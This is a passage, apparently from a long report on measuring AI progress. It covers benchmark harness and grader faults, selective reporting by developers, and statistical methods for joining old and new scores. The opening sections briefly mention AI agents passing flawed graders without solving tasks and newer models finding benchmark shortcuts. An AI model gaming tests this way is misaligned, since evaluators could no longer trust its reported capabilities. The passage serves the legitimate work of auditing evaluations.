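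Newer benchmarks have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues took reference solutions for DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and removed one block of changes at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. They also damaged the output of reference solutions for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which together make up a quarter of the current Artificial Analysis index. Defective work still passed the tests on 6 of the 33 Terminal-Bench tasks and 3 of the 39 science tasks that the researchers could check.

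In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) reports that a Berkeley team audited major agent benchmarks and got high scores without solving the tasks. A high score alone therefore can't rule out cheating, though the audit doesn't show that the models on those leaderboards cheated. If newer models find shortcuts more often than older ones, scores will rise even when the benchmark and its faults stay the same. Fixing the faults later will remove the unearned points, and the newest models will lose the most.

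### A test routine for harnesses

The simplest check is to run an agent that does nothing, which should score zero. It takes almost no effort and would have exposed the τ-bench fault before release. When the right action is to refuse a request, the grader must also check that the agent told the customer it was refusing, or an agent that does nothing will pass.

A score of zero for an agent that does nothing doesn't prove that the grader is strict enough. On 33 of the τ²-bench tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that the grader rejected such an agent but accepted some solutions with one step missing or one detail wrong. It rejected only 53% of these flawed solutions on average. Evaluators should therefore also submit reference solutions with a single step removed and confirm that the grader rejects them.

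Complete reference solutions should score full marks. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the reference solutions failed on 22 of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks, produced no verdict on 10, and couldn't run on another because its environment didn't build. Any model tested in that setup could have passed only about half the tasks, and evaluators who hadn't run the reference solutions would have blamed the model. At least some of the 33 failures probably came from the setup, because Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, which requires at least 39 passable tasks. Zhang and colleagues excluded all 33 tasks.

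Evaluators should rerun each task's reference solution regularly, because a task that worked at release can break when a website or software package changes. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have automated this check with a program that rebuilds a task and runs its reference solution whenever someone proposes a change. Evaluators can also test the grader with correct answers that differ in form from the reference. This would have revealed that the MCP-Atlas judge rejected correct paraphrases.

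Evaluators should count harness errors separately from wrong answers. Buchanan and colleagues set aside about 27% of the trials in their analysis of failures because of problems such as crashed environments, login errors and interrupted connections. If they had counted these as wrong answers, an agent with a true success rate of 60% would have scored about 44%.

Excluding harness errors can also bias a score. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, fails 70, and hits a harness error on 30. It scores 80% if the errors count as failures and 85.1% if evaluators exclude them. If it would have passed all 30, its score would be 86%. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the attempts that crashed under tight limits would have failed anyway, so excluding them would have inflated the model's score. Re-running the affected tasks is best. When that isn't possible, a tracker can publish the error rate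 and the range of possible scores, which is 80% to 86% in this example.

Evaluators should also read a random sample of transcripts, the full records of what the model did, from both successful and failed attempts. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for judging failures. The model is at fault if it ignores a requirement stated in the instructions, but the task is at fault if the requirement appears only in the hidden tests, even if the model also made other mistakes. For successes, evaluators should check that the model did the work rather than finding a way around it.

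AI models can help with this reading, but many of their warnings are wrong. Buchanan and colleagues compared their automated audit with the final list of Terminal-Bench repairs. The audit found 71.4% of the 28 repaired tasks, and 57.1% of its warnings were right, which works out to 20 of 35. These figures may overstate the audit's accuracy, because it had helped the maintainers decide which tasks to repair.

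Finally, evaluators should re-run a fixed model after every update to the harness, the host or the interface. Before trusting a new harness, they can compare it with an established one on the same model. Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmark software, made this comparison for τ²-bench with GPT-5.

| Tasks | Inspect Evals | Official leaderboard | Standard error (Inspect Evals) |
|---|---|---|---|
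| Retail | 82.5% | 81.6% | 3.6 points |
| Airline | 58.0% | 62.5% | 7.1 points |
| Telecom | 93.9% | 95.8% | 2.3 points |

All three differences are smaller than one standard error, so the comparison shows no sign of a fault. But a bug that lowered the airline score by 10 points could go unnoticed, because Inspect Evals ran each task only once. Evaluators need repeated runs and a task-by-task comparison to find smaller faults.

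The fixed model should also be an open one that evaluators run on their own machine, where it changes only when they change it, because a company can change a model behind its API. Running the model locally can reveal a fault in the harness but not one at an outside host, so evaluators who use hosts also need to run the same model through each host and compare the scores with their local ones.

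## Selective reporting of models, tests and settings

Published scores can mislead even when the harness and grader work perfectly, because someone chose which scores to publish. Developers choose which benchmarks, tasks, settings and model variants to include in their announcements, often after seeing the results. Trackers choose which models to test, re-test and drop, mostly based on cost and access. Developers' choices tend to make their own models look better, while gaps in a tracker's data can make progress look either faster or slower than it is.

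### Tasks left out of a benchmark

OpenAI (2025) tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 23 would not run on its infrastructure. Readers can work out how much this could matter. If a model scores *s* on *n* of a benchmark's *N* tasks, its score on the whole benchmark lies between two bounds:

lowest score = s × n ÷ N (it fails every omitted task)

highest score = (s × n + N − n) ÷ N (it passes every omitted task)

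For o3, 69.1% of 477 is about 330 tasks, so its full score is between 65.9% and 70.5%. The table adds o4-mini and two other models that OpenAI tested on 477 tasks. The published scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, which also gives the lower bound for GPT-4.1.

| Model | Published score | If all 23 fail | If all 23 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
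| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| o4-mini | 68.1% | 65.0% | 69.6% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |

GPT-5's lowest possible score is higher than o3's highest, so the omission can't explain the gain between them. The GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 announcements also list the same 23 omitted tasks, so OpenAI didn't choose new omissions to suit its newer model.

Comparisons with other companies are less reliable. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI added a note about the 477 tasks when it corrected its launch chart. The article also compares GPT-5's 74.9% with 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. To match 74.5% on all 500 tasks, GPT-5 would need to pass about 15 of the missing 23. At its usual success rate it would pass about 17, so it would probably stay ahead. But each score has a standard error of about 2 points,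 so a 0.4-point lead is weak evidence that GPT-5 is better.

Leaving out tasks probably changes scores much less than the bounds allow. Epoch AI leaves out 16 SWE-bench tasks that don't run reliably on its machines. It calculates that removing those tasks would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark's public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Small omissions matter more near the top of the scale. When Vals AI last updated its results, in September 2026, the top three models were within 0.8 points of each other, or four tasks out of 500.

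The reason for leaving tasks out matters too. Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* uses a random sample of only 50 tasks, which makes scores noisier without favouring any model. Tasks that fail to run on a company's machines are not a random sample, so they could be easier or harder than the rest.

### Choosing what to highlight

Developers can also highlight the test with the largest gain. The main text of OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement features the telecom part of τ²-bench, the customer-service simulation, while the detailed results at the end cover all three parts.

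| Part of τ²-bench | o3 | GPT-5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 58.2% | 96.7% | 38.5 |
| Retail | 80.2% | 81.1% | 0.9 |
| Airline | 64.8% | 62.6% | −2.2 |

The average gain is 12.4 points, less than a third of the highlighted gain. OpenAI published the data needed to calculate this, but a tracker that copied only the telecom score would overstate progress in customer service.

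Developers can also choose a test's settings, such as the grader. On MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions through a long conversation, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the benchmark's usual grader and 46.2% with o3-mini as the grader. OpenAI considered the usual grader unreliable and reported GPT-5's score, 69.6%, only with o3-mini. That is a good reason to switch, but anyone who compares 38.3% with 69.6% will overstate the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 by the 7.9 points that came from changing the grader.

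A developer can use different models for different tests. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for Meta's Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" in this way. If so, a table of Llama 4's scores could show a combination of abilities that no single model had.

### Private variants at Chatbot Arena

Llama 4 was also central to a dispute about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena. Its users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Developers could privately test unreleased variants on Arena, see how each one scored, and release the one they preferred.

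*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that over three months, Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 in the same period. The version published at the NeurIPS conference adds that the developer with 27 variants released one of them, which took second place.

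Releasing the best of several variants inflates the score, just as publishing the best of several runs does, but the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disagreed about how much. Theinflation simulated in the paper is a weak guide, because the paper's summary says that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, while its main text says that testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

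Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment in which they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the difference between the identical copies is noise because their error margins, roughly 20 points each way, overlap.

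That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points corresponds to random errors about half as large, which is plausible for variants with more votes.

New votes remove the luck from a score, but the developer may still have picked the variant whose style Arena's voters like best. LMArena sees this as a benefit, since it helps developers find their best model. The variant's score would then be a fair measure of its appeal to those voters, and a weaker guide to its general capability. (Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.)

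Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. But developers can still test several variants privately and withdraw them, and Arena hasn't adopted the study's main recommendation, to publish every variant's score permanently.

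### Gaps in a tracker's coverage

Singh and colleagues also criticised how the leaderboard dropped models. The leaderboard officially listed 47 as retired, but 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests. Arena scores depend on the opponents a model has faced, so a model that stops competing keeps a score based on older opponents and prompts. Arena now publishes a list of retired models.

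Other trackers have gaps because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. When Ho and colleagues introduced the method behind the ECI, they had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Running every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing.

Because the ECI adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty, a model doesn't score lower just because it was evaluated on harder benchmarks. But the ECI reduces a model's capability to a single number, so if a model is better at some things than others, its ECI depends on which benchmarks were used. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A Claude model with coding scores but no GeoBench score would therefore tend to get too high an ECI.

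Epoch's minimum of four benchmark scores limits this problem but doesn't remove it. For example, a model might perform at an ECI of 160 on mathematics benchmarks and 150 on everything else. If it has three mathematics scores and one other, and all four count equally, its overall ECI would be about 157.5. After eight more non-mathematics scores arrive, its ECI would fall to about 152.5, even though the model hasn't changed.

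The minimum also keeps specialised and little-known models off the chart, since few people test them. Ho and colleagues tried other minimums and got very similar results, so the minimum probably affects individual models more than the overall trend.

How much damage a gap does depends on why the score is missing. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) applies three standard statistical categories to AI tests:

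- Scores are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the model or the test, as when a connection fails by chance. These gaps add noise but no bias.
- Scores are *missing at random* if the gaps depend only on something the tracker has recorded. If a tracker runs a new benchmark only on recent models, for example, it can allow for each model's release date.
- Scores are *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the missing scores themselves, as when a developer leaves out a test because its model did badly. A tracker can't correct for this without making an assumption about the missing results.

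Scores are rarely missing from a tracker completely at random. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that popular models on popular benchmarks were over-represented in its collection of scores. Vals AI stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models because scores were close to the maximum, and METR couldn't re-estimate some older models because they were no longer available.

Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that developers may report only their better scores. To reduce the effect, Epoch also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. Epoch lists 14 of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI as relying on developers' reports, most of them older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. Cherry-picking on those tests would mainly raise the scores of older models, which would make progress look slower. Ho and colleagues found no statistically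 significant evidence of strategic reporting, but they could easily have missed it because so many combinations of model and benchmark have no score.

### Missing evaluation details

When two published scores disagree, readers need to know the settings used to produce them, but most databases don't include these. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) grouped 101,955 results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule, and found that 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test.

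For an ordinary benchmark, the standard required only the temperature and maximum output length. Agent benchmarks also needed details such as the limits on each run, which were missing in every case. The collection had reports from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers' included none.

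These figures probably overstate how much developers conceal, because the collection can miss details that a developer did publish. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 announcement, for example, links to a description of its SWE-bench setup. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes the database behind the results, shows how much a few large sources can affect such figures. The company or system that ran the model is missing from 98% of all entries, but from an average of 73% when each of the 31 data formats counts equally.

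The share of incomplete results has since fallen to 78% of 134,652 combinations in November 2026, according to the project's live dashboard, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*. But the collection also more than doubled in size, so the fall doesn't show that developers have become more open. If the June entries and the rules stayed the same, about a third of the new entries must be complete, and a few well-documented sources could have supplied most of those.

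### Self-reported and independent scores

A developer's score can be correct even when missing details make it hard to check. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on eight models and found no significant difference between its scores and the published ones for any of them.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 1.7 |
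| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

The published scores are 0.7 points higher than Epoch's on average. (Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used an outside evaluator's result that the company had endorsed.) This is good evidence against large, widespread inflation on this benchmark. It can't rule out small inflation, because a published score must differ from Epoch's by about 4 to 6 points to be significant.

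Epoch also included only the best model it had tested from each developer. This excluded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose published score was ten points above Epoch's measurement.

The finding provides little evidence about agent tests, because developers have far fewer settings to choose on a multiple-choice test like GPQA Diamond than on an agent test. Reuel and colleagues found that results reported only by the developer were most common on agent benchmarks (15.1%) and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%), so agent scores, which most need independent checks, are also less likely to get them.

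A difference between a developer's score and an independent one doesn't prove that the developer inflated its result. Independent scores can be too low, as some of Epoch's SWE-bench scores were before it upgraded its scaffold. They can also be higher than the developer's, as CAIS's SWE-bench Pro score for Claude Opus 4.6 was.

### Finding the effect of the gaps

A tracker can make selective reporting visible by publishing a grid of models against benchmarks, with the source of each score and the reason for each missing score. The EvalEval Coalition marks missing scores as "not reported" instead of estimating them, and keeps developers' results separate from outside results. A tracker should also distinguish tests that nobody ran from tests with unpublished results, when it knows which is which. This invented grid shows why missing scores matter.

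| Model | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| New model | 74 | 66 | not reported | not run | 70 |

The average rises by 15 points, but on the two tests that both models took, it rises by only 5, from 65 to 70. The other 10 points come from leaving out the two hardest tests.

Best-case and worst-case bounds are less helpful when whole tests are missing. If the new model could score anything from 0 to 100 on tests C and D, its average over all four tests could be from 35 to 85. An evaluator who assumes it did at least as well as the old model on both can raise the lower bound to 57.5, but should state that assumption beside the result.

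It is better to run the benchmarks that the developer left out. If a model does about as well as its ECI predicts on the published benchmarks but consistently worse than predicted on the omitted ones, the developer may have left out poor results. Evaluators need to run several omitted benchmarks, because a low score on just one could reflect a weakness at that kind of task rather than selective reporting.

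Trackers measuring a trend should also plot the gap between self-reported and independent scores over time. A constant excess in self-reported scores doesn't change the trend, but a growing excess looks like progress.

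## Finding the cause of a jump and joining old scores to new ones

When a tracker's line jumps, a reader can often narrow down the cause with checks that don't require running a model. It makes sense to start with these, because they show which models are worth re-running.

### Four checks for a sudden rise

Suppose a tracker's record goes from 40 to 75 in the month when a developer releases a new model. The reader can start by looking for anything else that changed between the dates of the two scores. The tracker's changelog may be incomplete, as Epoch's was when it raised its citation threshold, so the release notes of the benchmarks and scaffolds are worth reading too. A revision that coincides with the jump proves little by itself, because trackers and developers both publish so often that some revision will fall close to almost any release.

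A reader can next compare two vintages of the tracker to see whether the scores of unchanged models moved on the same day as the jump. If they did, the tracker probably changed its formula, grader or tasks. If they didn't, the reader still has to find out whether the tracker re-scored those models, because applying a new method only to new models leaves the old scores unchanged and puts the whole artefact in the new model's score. If models from several unrelated developers all do better than expected after the same date, a change of method is more likely than a breakthrough at one company.

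If the tasks changed, the reader can compare the two models on only the tasks both versions share. If the gap shrinks from 35 points to 15 on those tasks, the new tasks caused much of the original gap. If it stays at 35, the new tasks are not the main cause, but a different scaffold or grader could be, since it would also affect the shared tasks.

The last check is to run both models under both methods. It costs the most, but it is the only one of the four that directly measures the effect of new software or settings.

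Statistical offices have the same problem when they change a survey. Smith et al. (2024), in *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection*, give the example of a survey of foreign visitors that moves to tablets. Visitors might report more spending because they can read the questions in their own language. The recommended remedy is a parallel run, which starts as a small experiment with the new method alongside the usual survey. A paper from Statistics Netherlands, *Measuring discontinuities*, adds that statisticians can better estimate the size of the jump by modelling the whole series before and after the change. AI trackers have less to gain from this modelling, because new records are few and a real leap can coincide with a revision.

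### When the model and the method change together

Suppose the evaluators do run both models under both methods, and get these scores.

| | Old method | New method | Effect of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| New model | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Effect of the model | 10 | 20 | |

The tracker's line rose by 35 points, from 40 to 75. As in the frozen-model test, the split between method and model depends on which we change first. If we change the method first, it accounts for 15 points and the model for 20. If we change the model first, it accounts for 10 points and the method for 25.

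A common compromise is to average the two orders, which attributes 15 points to the model and 20 to the method. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The new model alone adds 10 points and the new method alone adds 15. The remaining 10 appear only when the new model runs under the new method, and the average splits them equally by convention. The 15 points attributed to the model therefore match neither measured gap between the models, which is 10 points under the old method and 20 under the new one.

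When there's a reason to prefer one method, using its result is better than averaging the two. If the old method had a faulty answer key, the 20-point gap under the new method is the better estimate of progress. If the new tasks had leaked into the new model's training data, the 10-point gap is safer. Averaging makes sense when nobody can tell which method better measures the ability in question.

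Noise can also create an apparent joint effect where none exists, because estimating the effect combines four uncertain scores. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the 10-point joint effect in this example would have a standard error of about 7 points if the chance errors in the four scores were independent.

METR, for example, tested o3 on old and new tasks with old and new software. Averaged over the two orders in which the tasks and software could be changed, the new tasks added 31.5 minutes to o3's time horizon and the new software subtracted 6.5. But METR gives o3's original horizon a range of 49 to 171 minutes, so it is uncertain whether the new software raised or lowered it.

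Each additional change doubles the number of combinations. Epoch's February 2026 upgrade changed three things at once, so a full comparison of one old and one new model would have taken 16 sets of runs.

### Chain-linking

Maintainers who know how much their tracker's method changed may want to publish one continuous line. Statistical offices do this by chain-linking, which rescales one series to match another at a point where both exist. According to Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper*, the country's price index is a chain of indices that each follow a fixed basket of goods. Statisticians join two baskets by expressing the weights of both at the prices of a common "link month".

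In an example from the State Bank of Pakistan's *Chaining or Splicing of Index Numbers*, the old index is 133 in 1992 and the new one is 83. Dividing 83 by 133 gives a factor of 0.62. Multiplying every old figure by this factor puts the old series on the new scale without changing its growth rates.

An AI tracker needs an anchor model in place of the shared year. This is an unchanged model that evaluators score under both the old and the new method to connect them. If the anchor scores 50 under the old method and 40 under the new one, the conversion factor is 0.8, so an older model's score of 30 becomes 24 under the new method.

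When two series are linked at a single point, anything unusual about that point affects all the earlier values. For price indices that are seldom updated, the IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* recommends a whole year over a single month as the reference period, because prices in any one month can be unusual. A tracker can similarly use several anchors instead of one.

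In 2014, Britain's Office for National Statistics joined old and new figures for capital investment by rescaling each detailed old series to match the new one's 1997 value, then adding up the results. *How Not to Backcast Time Series Data* (Martin, 2025) reports that this raised Britain's measured growth in the 1950s, erased a couple of well-known recessions and removed a thirty-year decline in companies' share of profits. Martin blames both the method and the poor quality of the old detailed data, and argues that the extraordinary differences between some old and new series should have been a warning. Trackers can also check a joined series for implausible results. If it shows GPT-4 no better than GPT-3.5, the link is faulty.

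Multiplying every old figure by the same factor also assumes that the old series was always off by the same proportion. *A Mixed Splicing Procedure for Economic Time Series* describes the assumptions behind the usual methods as extreme, and proposes a method that lets the user divide the correction between the old series' level and its growth. How to divide it depends on what caused the gap. If the grader was too strict from the beginning, all the old scores may need correcting, but if the old tasks leaked into training data only recently, the early scores need no correction.

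### Equating with anchor models

Makers of school and university exams have more developed methods, because they write new questions every year and need this year's scores to mean the same as last year's. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, reserves the word "equating" for conversions that make scores from two versions interchangeable. Among other things, the versions must measure the same ability under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. A conversion that doesn't meet these requirements is only a "linking". When a science category moves from exam questions to work at a terminal, no calculation can equate the old and new scores, because the two formats test different abilities.

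The conversion between scores on two different tests can also differ between groups of test-takers. Moses describes how the conversion between combined scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests, differed for men and women, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT score and a quarter of the ACT score. Similarly, a conversion based on Claude models may not suit Gemini models if one version of a benchmark has more coding tasks and the other has more image tasks.

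Exam boards usually connect two versions of a test through shared questions, but they can also use people who took both. *Common-person equating with the Rasch model* compared the two methods on 14 forms of a reading test that had no questions in common, and got practically equivalent results. Anchor models serve the same purpose as those people. A frozen model has the advantage of starting each test in the same state, whereas a person may be tired by the second test or have learned from the first.

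A shift in plain percentage points makes a poor conversion, because it can push a score above 100. Log-odds avoid this. For a score *s* between 0 and 1,

log-odds = ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the values run to plus and minus infinity at 100% and 0%. The unit is called a logit. This is the scale on which the Epoch index's curve becomes a straight line. With several anchors,

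shift = average of (log-odds of new score − log-odds of old score)

To convert an old score, evaluators add the shift to its log-odds and turn the result *x* back into a score with 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here is an invented example with three anchors and a new version that is harder than the old one.

| Anchor | Old score | New score | Old log-odds | New log-odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 22% | −0.85 | −1.27 | −0.42 |
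| B | 50% | 35% | 0.00 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| C | 70% | 60% | 0.85 | 0.41 | −0.44 |

The average shift is −0.49. Suppose a fourth model scored 60% on the old version and its developer has since withdrawn it. Its log-odds were 0.41, so the converted value is −0.09 (calculated from unrounded figures), or about 48%. A successor that scores 55% on the new version is about seven points better, although the raw scores fell from 60% to 55%.

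Chain-linking would have given a less stable answer. The ratios of new to old scores are 0.73, 0.70 and 0.86, so the withdrawn model's converted score would be 44%, 42% or 51%, depending on the anchor.

The three shifts differ, and that gives a measure of the link's uncertainty. Their standard deviation is 0.11, so the standard error of the average is 0.11 ÷ √3, or 0.06. With so few anchors, a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors each way, and the withdrawn model's converted score could be anywhere from 41% to 55%. The successor's lead might be nothing. Ten anchors with the same scatter would narrow the interval to between 46% and 50%. (Both intervals leave out the noise in the withdrawn model's own score.)

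This calculation is a simplified form of the Rasch model, which gives each question its own difficulty. Good evidence supports Rasch methods when data are scarce. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, tested 69 methods on 1,000 real exams. They split each exam into two forms with some shared questions and used all the candidates to calculate the true conversion between the forms. They then measured how closely each method matched that conversion with samples of 50 to 2,000 candidates per form. With 100 candidates or fewer, Rasch methods and a new method based on odds did best. Many traditional methods also failed to adjust fully when one group was much abler than the other, which is normal when new models take a new version. However, the smallest sample was 50 people per form, and a tracker rarely has even ten anchors.

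An ordinary regression line is unsuitable for the conversion because it pulls extreme scores towards the average. If the correlation between two versions is 0.9, a model that is 2 standard deviations above average on the old version is predicted to be 1.8 above on the new one. Converting that back with a second regression gives 1.62. Regression would lower record scores the most, and these matter most for tracking progress.

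### When one shift is not enough

A single shift works only if the new version moves weak and strong models by about the same amount. Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests*, a guide to Rasch software, recommends plotting the anchors' new values against their old ones. If the slope of the line is close to 1, a shift is enough. In the invented example it is 0.99. If the slope is far from 1, the two scales differ like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the conversion has to stretch as well as shift. Burga León, in *Common-Item (or Common Person) Equating with Different Test Discriminations*, gives the formula:

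converted value = new mean + (old value − old mean) × (new standard deviation ÷ old standard deviation)

The means and standard deviations are those of the anchors.

METR's January 2026 revision needs this kind of conversion because it lowered the time horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. METR published old and new estimates side by side for seven models, and the geometric mean of the new-to-old ratios is 0.96. Using 0.96 as a single conversion factor would make it look as if almost nothing had changed.

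On a logarithmic scale, the slope for these seven models is about 1.27, so the new suite widens the differences between them by roughly a quarter. That widening depends almost entirely on the two versions of GPT-4. Without them, the slope for the other five models, all from 2025, is 1.06.

The difference matters most for the oldest models, which METR did not re-estimate. A 30-second horizon on the old suite converts to about 8 seconds using all seven anchors, but to about 27 seconds using only the five from 2025. METR's long-run trend leaves the old estimates unchanged, which effectively assumes that they need no conversion. In Benton and Carroll's exams, 38 methods outperformed that assumption in every scenario the two researchers tried.

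Adding the same amount to every model's old score can also fail when an answer key is corrected. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath's Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro's score moved by about 0.5 logits and GPT-5.5 Pro's by 1.7. Tier 4 has fewer than 50 problems, so some of the difference may be chance, but errors in an answer key limit how high scores can go, which holds back strong models most.

Two versions of a benchmark can also differ too much in difficulty for their scores to be linked reliably. *Linking Tests with the Rasch Model* (Ingebo, 1997) recommends that the average difficulties of two tests differ by only about 0.3 logits, and reports that a full logit is too much for a stable link. A model that scored 50% on the old version would score 27% on a new version one logit harder, or 73% on one a logit easier. Publishers often replace a benchmark because models have nearly solved it, and in those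 cases the difference is likely to be more than one logit.

### Anchors that mislead

Scores near 0% or 100% make poor anchors. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, one extra success adds 0.04 logits if it moves a model from 50% to 51%, but 0.70 logits if it moves the model from 98% to 99%. A lucky guess near the top could therefore outweigh everything the other anchors contribute. At exactly 100% the log-odds are infinite, so Epoch AI cuts scores off at 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting its index. In a simple average of shifts, the result would depend heavily on where the cut-off was set. It's safer to drop these anchors or give them less weight.

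Contamination can distort the conversion even in the middle of the range. Suppose anchor B saw some of the old tasks in training and would otherwise have scored 42% on them instead of 50%. Without that exposure, the average shift would be −0.39, and the withdrawn model's 60% would convert to about 50% instead of 48%. The contaminated anchor therefore makes the new version look harder than it is, lowers the converted scores of older models, and adds two or three points of progress that didn't happen. If B had trained on the new tasks instead, the error would go the other way. The cleanest anchors are models that finished training before anyone published either version.

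An anchor whose shift differs from the others' may be contaminated, and exam boards have rules for removing such outliers. *Different Methods of Adjusting for Form Difficulty Under the Rasch Model* compares four ways to calculate the shift, including a plain average and an average after removing outliers by a 0.3-logit rule. But according to Winsteps, repeated trimming biases the link when the outliers lie mostly on one side. If the outliers are the strongest models, removing them makes the remaining shifts consistent and hides the fact that the new version affects strong models' scores differently.

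Many anchors disappear. METR left out models that developers had withdrawn, models such as GPT-2 that needed major changes to the scaffold, and models too far behind the leading ones to affect the trend. These reasons all tend to remove old or weak models, so the loss is worst at the low end of the scale, where a long-run trend most needs anchors.

Errors also build up when a tracker links several versions in a row. If each link has a standard error of 0.06 logits and the errors are independent, the standard error across four links is about 0.12 logits, or three percentage points for a model near 50%. Moses notes that from 1994 to 2016 the SAT's makers linked each new form to four old ones, so that one bad link would do less damage. Trackers could also use a check that Ingebo suggests, in which evaluators link version 1 directly to version 3 and compare the result with the sum of the links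 through version 2. A large disagreement means that at least one of the three links is wrong.

### What to ask of a joined series

A reader needs to know how many anchors connect a joined series before trusting it. The practical minimum in Winsteps is five, spread across the range of ability. For series linked by shared tasks instead of shared models, Moses reports long-standing advice to use at least 20 tasks, or 20% of the test.

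The anchors' scores should also cover the full range of scores that the tracker converts, because the conversion is an extrapolation beyond the weakest and strongest anchors. Most anchors should score between about 10% and 90% on both versions.

The third requirement is to include the link's uncertainty in the error bars of every converted score. Benton and Carroll advise calculating this uncertainty at the scores people will use, because a link can be accurate in the middle of the score range and poor at the ends. Readers can then compare the uncertainty with the claimed gain. In the example with three anchors, the link alone could be wrong by about seven points, as much as the successor's lead.

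METR's seven published pairs of old and new scores are enough in number. But the weakest model among them had an old horizon of more than five minutes, while GPT-2's was a few seconds, so the pairs are little help in converting the earliest part of the trend.

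## Whether the measured speed-up since 2024 is real

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons both show AI improving faster since about 2024 than before. There is good evidence that AI progress has sped up, at least on tasks that a program can grade, but much weaker evidence for any exact size of the speed-up.

### How Epoch AI found the break

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the highest ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and kept the 17 that set a record when they came out. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and chose 8 April 2024 because it gave the smallest squared errors.

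Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch also compared the fits using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The two-line fit scored better on both, by 13.5 to 1 on one and 5.7 to 1 on the other. With only 17 data points, a common small-sample correction reduces the first figure to about 4 to 1. Epoch then repeated the analysis on resampled data, which gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope and 13 to 18 for the later one. These intervals don't overlap, but the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

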